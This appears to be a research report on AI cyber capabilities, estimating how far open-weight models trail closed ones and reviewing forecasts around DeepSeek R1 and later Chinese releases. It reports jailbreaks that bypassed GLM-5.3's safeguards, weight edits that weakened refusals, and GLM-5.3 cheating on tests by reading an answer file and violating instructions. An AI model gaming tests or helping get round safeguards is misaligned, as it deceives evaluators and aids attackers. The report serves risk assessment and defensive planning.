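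If this pattern extends to dangerous tasks, the advantage of combining models should shrink as they improve. However, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while the advantage of combining them depends on how often both fail at the same task. Two models could agree on every quiz question that both get wrong and still fail at entirely different exploits. Multiple-choice tests are also a poor guide to long tasks, in which models can fail in many different ways.

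Agreement on wrong answers matters most to someone who can't check the result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but the majority's answer was right on only 84.3%, because the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is less impressive than it looks. If 15 people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right about 99% of the time.

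A user benefits from a union of models only if they can pick out the right answer. Picking the right answer, like choosing a single model, is easier for exploits than for laboratory protocols. If several models make the same mistake in a protocol, a novice who can't test it could be worse off than with one model, because the agreement looks like confirmation.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

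A cyberattack that relies on a new software flaw requires finding the flaw and then exploiting it. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the trend on the Cyber-ECI was in exploitation. In its June 2026 analysis, Epoch AI gave this lead a 90% interval of three to thirteen months and put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos Preview had a comparable lead in finding flaws. Epoch AI thought earlier models were already very good at this and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

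One of its examples was curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. Several AI tools had already examined the code, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. This could mean that older models find flaws about as well, or that curl had few flaws left for any tool to find.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, reports giving eight models the code containing one of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All eight detected it, including a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The company concluded that no model is consistently best across cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Qwen3 32B, which had done well on that flaw, classified the code containing another one as safe. It also reports a separate test by Vidoc, in which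 Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a flaw in three runs out of three and GPT-5.4 in none. Getting the same result in all three runs makes luck a less likely explanation for the difference.

The AISLE test was much easier than finding a flaw in half a million lines of code, where most of the work is deciding where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models saw short pieces of code, with hints. AISLE says its full system has found previously unknown flaws in curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL, but that is evidence about the whole system, not just the small models inside it.

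If many models can find flaws but few can exploit them, the attacker's best model for exploiting flaws limits the attack. Someone with Mythos Preview can save money by adding a cheaper model to search for flaws but gains little else, and an excellent searcher adds little for someone without access to a strong exploiter. In this case the two sides of the inequality are equal, and the composite does no better on its weakest subtask than the best single model.

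Results from *CyberBinGym* are consistent with this. In each task, an agent gets the compiled program from before and after a security update, without the source code. The agent has to identify the flaw the update fixed, trigger it, and then use the old version to take a secret from a server.

| Agent's model | Triggered the flaw | Exploited the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
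| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 had the best average on both subtasks, so choosing the best model for each would not improve on its averages. It exploited 20 of the 100 programs, and the other two agents exploited only two that it did not. Some of the tasks may be impossible, in which case the exploitation figures understate the models' abilities.

Combining models that are best at different subtasks can bring little improvement. Shi and colleagues tested the defensive version of the chain, in which an agent finds a flaw in a program's source code, proves it is real by making the program crash, and repairs it. On paper, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 complement each other well. On 615 tasks with a limit of $10 each, GPT-5.2-Codex was best at finding flaws, at 30.2%, but repaired only 58.5% of the flaws that the researchers pointed out. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of those but found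 flaws in only 24.9% of the tasks.

Opus repaired about 77% of the flaws it found. If it repaired the same share of the flaws GPT-5.2-Codex found, the two models together would complete about 23.3% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 22.6% on its own because it was close to the best at both stages, so combining the two specialists would have improved on it by less than one percentage point.

Part of the contrast came from the budget. Opus cost more per token, and the spending limit cut short over half of its runs. Without the limit it completed 34.1% of the tasks, more than any of the others had managed within it. Newer models no longer had crossing profiles at all. On a larger set of 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at both finding and repairing under the same limit, so the composite was simply GPT-5.4. An uneven pattern among one generation of models may last only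 until the next release, which is a reason to recalculate the composite as often as the series for single models. (The effect of combining on crossing dates depends on how long such patterns last.)

A model doesn't always have to find the flaw, because a software maker's fix reveals where it was, and anyone who hasn't installed the update remains exposed. In *CyberBinGym*'s test on 20 programs, the Codex agent's exploit rate was 25% when it had the updated version to compare and 10% when it didn't. Epoch AI's research listing, *Open-weight models*, summarises a test from October 2026 in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had in effect completed the subtask of finding the flaws, so a model that was weak at it would have been just as useful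 to an attacker, provided it could write the exploits.

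## How far open-weight models trail the leading closed models

Anyone whom the AI companies refuse or ban can still download the best open-weight model. That person gets a dangerous ability later than the leading companies' customers do, and the lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's level of ability. Governments and security teams use the lag to judge how long they have to prepare, but estimates from the past year range from three to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the analysts measured.

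### Looking back and looking forward

The lag between open-weight and closed models can be defined looking backward or forward. The backward-looking lag is the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model equals, which analysts can calculate from existing test results. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open-weight model equals today's best closed model. Defenders need the forward-looking lag, which must always be forecast.

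If both kinds of model improve steadily, the two lags are:

backward-looking lag = gap in points / speed of closed models

forward-looking lag = gap in points / speed of open-weight models

Suppose the best closed model is eight ECI points ahead of the best open-weight model and closed models gain 14 points a year. The backward-looking lag is then about seven months. Open-weight models will need almost ten months to reach the level of today's best closed model if they gain 10 points a year, and about five months if they gain 20.

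The backward-looking lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Suppose a closed model took the lead in January, a better one replaced it in March, and an open-weight model equalled the January model in June. The lag in June is five months counted from the January release and three months counted from the March release. Either way, it then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the average lag over all days is longer than the lag on release days.

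### Clocks that are still running

Analysts can measure lag on a benchmark by choosing several threshold scores, for example every five points from 5% upwards, and timing the gap between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each one. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to pass several of the same ones, a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models account for several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair should count only once, or a single big leap would dominate the average.

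At any given time, there are some capability thresholds that closed models have passed and open-weight models haven't, and leaving these out biases the estimated lag. Suppose open-weight models take three months to match closed models on half of all thresholds and nine months on the other half, so the true average lag is six months. Of the thresholds that closed models passed six months ago, open-weight models have matched only the three-month half, so the average lag for matched thresholds is three months. Counting the unmatched thresholds at their current lag of six months raises the average only to 4.5. Open-weight models have matched all the thresholds that closed models passed a year ago, so the average for those is correct. A chart of the averages for matched thresholds would therefore show the lag falling from six months to three when nothing had changed.

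One remedy is to date each gap by when it closed. Every gap in the average is then complete, and recent gaps are fairly comparable with old ones. But this describes only closed gaps, because it leaves out every threshold that no open-weight model has passed yet. A forecast has to include those unfinished gaps, counting each as at least as long as it has lasted so far. Medical researchers do the same for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The forecast then assumes that current gaps will close at about the same rate as earlier gaps did at the same age, which may be wrong after an unusually large leap in capability.

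A 2026 analysis measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores, using about 110 gaps across 17 benchmarks and dating each gap by when it closed. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish. It was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Not every leading model has taken every test, so the recorded date on which closed or open-weight models first reached a score threshold may be too late. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 decide which thresholds to reject because of missing models, and overruled it only to accept more. The winner's curse probably also lengthens the measured lag, because most benchmarks test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a threshold early by luck.

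### General ability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven ECI points, since January 2023. It repeated the estimate for January to May 2026 and found a gap of four months, or eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. It re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient, since a model that is probably worse can still count as equal. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

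The choice of rule can matter more than that for a single model. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scores about 152 in Epoch AI's September data. The closed frontier passed that level on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.1, so the strict rule gives a lag of seven months. If GLM-5.2 came out ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) in 6% of resamples and ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) in 4%, the lenient rule would count it as equal to the frontier until early February 2026, and the lag would be a little over four months.

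The strict figure of six months is a better central estimate than the lenient figure of four. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, an eight-point gap corresponds to a lag of nearly seven months. The lenient rule also gives shorter lags when the scores are noisier, because more models then overlap. It is still useful to a cautious planner as an estimate of how small the lag could plausibly be.

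The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separately reached a similar result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI combined benchmarks in software, science, mathematics and cybersecurity using a statistical method like the ECI's. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

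Narrower measures of ability give longer lags. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning with photos of partly built IKEA furniture. In August 2025, it estimated that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the frontier within a year. A novice who cannot run a large model may therefore face a longer lag than the usual estimates suggest.

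### Cyber skills

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or exploiting a website. The tasks ranged in difficulty from the level of a technical non-expert to that of an expert with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every difficulty level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which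 came out five months before it.

The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

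AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long operation. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

CAISI's cyber result for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's narrow tasks, although the two institutes used different tests. CAISI found the model similar to Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of a little over four months. It was still far behind the newest closed models:

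| Share achieved | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (steps towards a working Chrome exploit) | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| CTF-Archive (285 hard capture-the-flag challenges) | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |

These gaps were still open in July, and AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, gave some evidence on this question. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

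In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached the kind of ability for which the company had restricted Mythos Preview. They wrote that it could build complete exploits autonomously, and cited a CAISI assessment from 17 September that rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance, so the two models look about equal on this test. The lag behind Mythos Preview was a little under five months, from 7 April to the end of August.

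On one of Anthropic's private tests, in which a model must take control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. That suggests GLM-5.3 is better than the February frontier, but the numbers are small. A model with a 1% chance of success on each task would fail all 100 about 37% of the time.

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for the same model. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, with a score that matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that puts it level with the leading closed models of late January or February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Barry's figure is probably the better guide to overall cyber ability because the Cyber-ECI draws on many benchmarks, while Anthropic's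 comparison uses one public benchmark. Anthropic's figure may be more informative about browser exploitation.

There is less evidence on Moonshot's Kimi K3. AISI planned to test it once Moonshot published the weights, which the company had said it would do at the end of July. In the CyberBinGym tests, Kimi K3 was much closer to GPT-5.6 at triggering flaws than at turning them into attacks.

### Why the estimates differ

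| Estimate | Published | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average for January–May 2026 | 4 (6 under the strict rule) |
| Threshold clocks | 2026 | 17 benchmarks of various abilities | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4–7 |
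| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general and cyber | about 6 general, about 4 cyber |
| Anthropic's ExploitBench result | September 2026 | GLM-5.3, browser exploits | just under 5 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |

(The CAISI and Anthropic lags follow from the release dates of the models they compared.)

Some of the variation comes only from the date at which the lag is measured. CAISI and AISI measured GLM-5.2's lag from its release day, when the lag was shortest. By 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Opus 4.6 was more than six months old and GLM-5.2 was still the best open-weight cyber model either institute had assessed. Someone relying on open-weight models that summer was therefore between four and six months behind on narrow cyber tasks.

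The gap also depends on the length of the task, and short tests tend to favour open-weight models. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports a test by the security company Semgrep on one common type of website flaw, in which GLM-5.2 scored 39% and two configurations of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%, so the harness made more difference than the model. An open-weight model can therefore match a closed one at a single subtask, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform in a 32-step attack, where a model has to keep a plan going for hours.

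The lag a forecaster should use depends on the misuser. The four-month lag from the narrow tasks better fits a skilled criminal, who can take over when the model stalls. For a novice who needs the model to run the whole attack, the forecaster should use the longer lag from the ranges.

### Public tests and memorised answers

Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private tests. Contamination and tuning inflate scores especially on public tests. Epoch AI says its four-month estimate may understate the true gap, partly because open-weight developers do more of this tuning.

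GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by more on CAISI's own coding tests than on standard benchmarks. Z.ai reported that on standard coding benchmarks GLM-5.2 stood roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. On an uncontaminated coding test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6, a lag of more than four months. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, they scored 42% and 78%.

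As well as memorisation, difficulty could explain the wider gap on PortBench. PortBench is harder for GLM-5.2, and a test on which most models do well leaves less room for differences to show. Against Opus 4.8, the gap widened much less, from 12 points to 19. But in CAISI's comparison with Opus 4.6, the ranking of the models changed, and a difference in difficulty alone would not normally do that.

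Private tests have errors too, and some make the lag look too long. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through third-party hosts that promise not to store data, and a badly configured host lowers the score. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's reported results. Companies that make closed models have also had access to parts of some "private" benchmarks, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. If that access inflated their scores, closed models seemed to reach a given level of ability earlier than they did, which makes the measured lag too long. The true lag on general ability may therefore be somewhat shorter than the 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, though probably longer than the 4 to 6 on public ones.

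Models can also score well on cybersecurity tests by recalling memorised code. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's code engine that have been public for some time, and researchers may have published exploits or analyses of them. GLM-5.3 came out more than four months after Mythos Preview, so its training data may include more of this material, which would inflate its score in Anthropic's comparison. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped sharply on newer flaws, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

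Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is a better test of whether GLM-5.3 can exploit flaws it hasn't seen. The model turned security fixes into exploits before users had the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that an attacker could use one of these exploits to read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who merely loaded a web page. Probably nobody had published exploits for flaws that new, so memory can't easily explain the result. But the fixes showed GLM-5.3 where the flaws were, so the experiment didn't test its skill at finding them.

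A model can also score well by breaking the rules of a test. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, covers tests by the company Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. When a model uses a shortcut that exists only in the test, such as a readable answer file, its score overstates its ability and makes the lag look shorter than it is. The score still reflects real ability if the shortcut would also work against a real target, and a misuser wouldn't mind that the model had ignored its instructions.

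### Which closed models count

The lag also depends on which closed models are in the comparison. The ECI includes only models with enough public results, and Mythos Preview isn't among them. Epoch AI notes that such omissions may also make its estimate of the gap too small, since companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. The lag is longer when measured from the date a company had a model instead of the date it released it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026, so by that measure GLM-5.3 trailed it by about six months instead of a little under five.

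The lag shrinks if the comparison includes only what the public can use. CAISI switched off some safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to measure their full ability. OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely in the ExploitGym tests. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests from CAISI, but it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks of up to 300 turns each. For an ordinary subscriber who wants to write exploits and can't get round the filters, GLM-5.2 may already have been the better tool in June.

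The safeguards on GLM-5.3 were also weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic chose the techniques and has an interest in the comparison. The weak safeguards matter less than they would on a closed model, because users can edit an open-weight model's parameters to weaken its refusals. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 and that the model could still perform most of its normal tasks.

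The right comparison depends on the question. To predict when people without access to closed models will reach a capability threshold, a forecaster should start from the date when any closed model, including restricted releases, first reached it with safeguards off. To predict how much an open-weight release adds to the public's abilities, they should compare it with the closed models the public can use, with safeguards on.

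### Preparation time

AISI calls the lag preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models, who can use them to find and repair weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners for this purpose. Fasano and colleagues write that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the partners got access.

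Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until its owner has repaired it and users have installed the repair. The time that defenders can actually use is shorter than the lag:

spare time = lag − wait for access − time to find and repair − time for users to update

Suppose open-weight models trail the leading closed models by five months. A software company waits one month for access to a restricted closed model and spends two months finding and repairing flaws, and its customers take six weeks to install the update. They finish two weeks before open-weight models catch up. If the lag turns out to be four months, the customers are exposed for two weeks. Since lags vary, a company that plans for the average lag will be late about half the time. The low end of the estimates, about four months for cyber skills, is a safer basis for planning.

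The Firefox experiment showed that published fixes help attackers during the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers. Defenders who use a restricted model to find thousands of flaws will publish thousands of fixes, and attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to turn each fix into an exploit. Shipping updates faster therefore protects users even if the lag between open-weight and closed models doesn't change.

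The lag also doesn't delay misusers who already have closed models, such as a state that has stolen a model's weights, a criminal with a stolen key and a working jailbreak, or a leaker inside a vetted organisation. Attacks don't follow immediately when an open-weight model matches a closed one on a test, because misusers still need a harness, targets and computers. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model's success there shows what it can do against a poorly defended network.

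Defenders also can't wait for an official measurement before they act. GLM-5.2's weights appeared on 16 June, and NIST (2026), the agency that includes CAISI, released its assessment on 17 July. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after Z.ai was due to publish the weights. By then anyone could have downloaded a copy, and Z.ai couldn't take it back. Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders some warning, but many organisations take much longer to install updates. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open-weight models so far.

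People disagree about whether the release of an open-weight model is mainly bad news for defenders. Defenders get the same model as attackers, often at a lower price than the closed models it matches, and can run it without sending private data to another company. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, thought this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders. A company like Hugging Face, with skilled staff and its own computers, can start using a new model within hours. A hospital depends on its suppliers to find the flaws and on its own staff to install the updates, so for the hospital the release of the weights mostly sets a deadline for that work.

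## DeepSeek-R1, later Chinese releases and forecasts built on US laboratories

Estimates of the lag cover only developers that analysts already follow, so a forecast can also go wrong by leaving out the company that ends up setting the date. Because the best available capability is a maximum across all models, such an omission can make the forecast crossing date too late but never too early, and better data on the listed developers doesn't correct it. The best-known example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, after a year in which prominent figures had put China or open-weight models one to three years behind.

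### Forecasts made before R1

Some forecasters asked how far China trailed the United States, and others asked how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. R1 was both Chinese and open-weight, so it tested both kinds of forecast.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told TIME after a trip to China that the country was two to three years behind the US. Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reported the same view in May 2024. By November, two months before R1, he had reversed it. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) quotes him as saying that limits on chip exports had "worked for a while". According to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he also told Bloomberg that his estimate of two to two and a half years had been wrong, because Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen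 now rivalled the best American ones. The models he named to Bloomberg did not include DeepSeek's.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote in 2024 that open-weight models had lagged by a "fairly consistent" 24 months since GPT-2, in a question that a user later copied to Manifold, a play-money prediction market. His latest example was the gap between GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which TIME put at 16 months when it covered an Epoch AI study in November 2024. The study's lead researcher, Ben Cottier, put the general lag at about a year. TIME added that the gap could shrink further if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. DeepSeek narrowed the gap instead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Llama 4 Maverick soon ended the momentum DeepSeek's R1 had given open models.

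The most precise forecast came from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), which pools many people's predictions. On 7 October 2024 it asked whether a Chinese organisation's model would rank in the top three on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, within twelve months. By late November the pooled estimate was 24%, according to a copy of the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). The question closed on 23 January, three days after R1's release, because R1 had ranked third. The estimate was then 30%. Events with a 24% chance happen about a quarter of the time, so one such event doesn't discredit the forecast. The speed was more surprising, because if the 24% had been spread evenly over the year, the chance of a top-three rank within the two months it took was about 5%.

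The RAND question also shows that a list of companies can leave out the one that matters. Its examples of Chinese developers were Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but not DeepSeek. R1 still counted because the question covered any organisation headquartered in mainland China.

People who followed AI closely were less confident that open models would stay behind. In autumn 2024, one trader in the Manifold market *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat OpenAI's o1 model?* placed an order at 50% on Yes, although other traders were still arguing about which benchmarks and which version of o1 should count. Before R1's release, a trader in a Manifold question about a Chinese rival to OpenAI's o3 pointed out that DeepSeek had already previewed a reasoning model and had since produced a much better base model to build on. Anyone following DeepSeek could have seen from this public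 information how it might build R1.

### What was surprising about R1

DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights and a technical report under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and allowed customers to train their own models on the answers they bought. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. R1's ability, cost and free release were not equally surprising, although commentators describe the model as a shock.

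How surprising R1's ability should have been depends on the test. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* quotes DeepSeek's own paper, in which R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2%, with near-ties on other mathematics and programming problems. Results like these are the basis for the 4.3-month lag after o1-preview. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 fell short of o1-preview on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and that no open model had caught up eleven months after o1-preview's release. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 was 12 points behind o1-preview on their own mix of benchmarks, and that a revised R1 caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview.

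If the true lag was between 4.3 and 8.5 months, a one-year forecast was about four to eight months too long, and a two-year forecast was more than fifteen months too long. The surprise was therefore large for people who relied on Schmidt's or Carlini's figure and moderate for those who relied on Epoch AI's. Some forecasters would say that open models had caught up even earlier. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2023, covered several future years. It resolved Yes for 1 January 2025, 19 days before R1's release.

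None of these forecasts mentioned cost, so R1 did not contradict any specific prediction about it. The difference in price was large, but prices include profit and are weak evidence of training cost. Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating that cost, but Epoch AI (2025) found this implausible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, although its o1 figure is a speculative guess. It also says that many claims about R1's low cost are overstated. R1 had the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, which the company had released a month earlier, so anyone who had studied V3 had already seen much of the saving.

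The open release of R1's weights was the least surprising part to anyone who knew DeepSeek, since V3 was open-weight too. But it had the most lasting effect on forecasts, because other Chinese companies copied it. Baidu had committed itself to closed models, then released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason. A forecaster who assumed Baidu's models would stay closed would have been wrong about who could use them, even with a perfect estimate of their capability.

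### Whether the gap kept shrinking

The analysis of about 110 closed gaps found that the lag of open-weight models was smallest around R1 and grew afterwards. This suggests that they didn't draw level, though many people expected them to after R1. But two other analyses found the lag shrinking.

yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds the widest gap, almost ten months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The gap then falls to between two and three and a half months. The two accounts agree about R1, which came out a month after V3 and cut the gap sharply, and disagree about the following year. The choice of index explains at least part of the disagreement. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and these are areas where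 developers can train directly for the test.

Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras and claim that the time an open model takes to match an era's first closed model has halved each time, most recently from 8.5 months for reasoning models to 4.8 months for agents. But they count the 4.8 months from Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2, which OpenAI was offering at the time, scored higher on their own tests. An open model took six months to match GPT-5.2, which makes the fall from 8.5 months less than a third. Three eras are also too few to establish a pattern, and an open model that matches an era's first closed model may still trail the closed models available by then. They concede that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 beats it on their benchmarks.

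The evidence fits a fluctuating lag of several months better than a lag shrinking toward zero. Epoch AI also forecast this pattern for Chinese companies on 7 April 2026, and thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. Later releases can be used to test that forecast.

### The releases of 2026

DeepSeek V4 came out on 24 April. Forecasters had expected a strong successor to V3 and R1, and V4 fell short of what some expected. One of the analysts who timed the 110 gaps wrote that it had shortened the lag less than expected. V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier, on the Artificial Analysis index, but Sonnet was not Anthropic's strongest line of models.

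Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June under the MIT License. It lagged by four to seven months on most measures, which fitted Epoch AI's forecast. Z.ai had replaced DeepSeek as the leading open-weight developer within two months. This would have upset a forecast that followed DeepSeek alone, but Epoch AI's forecast covered Chinese developers as a group.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), it had 2.8 trillion parameters, the most of any open-weight model, and ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. This time commentators overestimated the model. Before Epoch AI had tested it, scaling01 guessed an ECI of 156–157, another commentator guessed 157–158, and scaling01's followers guessed 158–159. A formula that converts Artificial Analysis scores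 into ECI points gave 158.3. The first results implied about 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, the formula's error amounts to more than two months of progress. People who had underestimated DeepSeek in 2024 could easily overestimate Chinese models in 2026 by trusting the index on which those models looked best.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Developers first train a base model to predict text from an enormous collection, then post-train it, partly by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and added more practice in artificial environments. This is the company's own account, but that summer DeepSeek had also improved a version of V4 this way.

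The gains were uneven. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing Z.ai's documentation, reports that the score on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, rose from 77% to 85%, while the number of flaws exploited within two hours in ExploitGym rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai wrote that these abilities had developed faster than it expected, with the most growth in the later steps of an attack. A forecaster who watched for new base models or large new data centres would have had no warning of these gains either.

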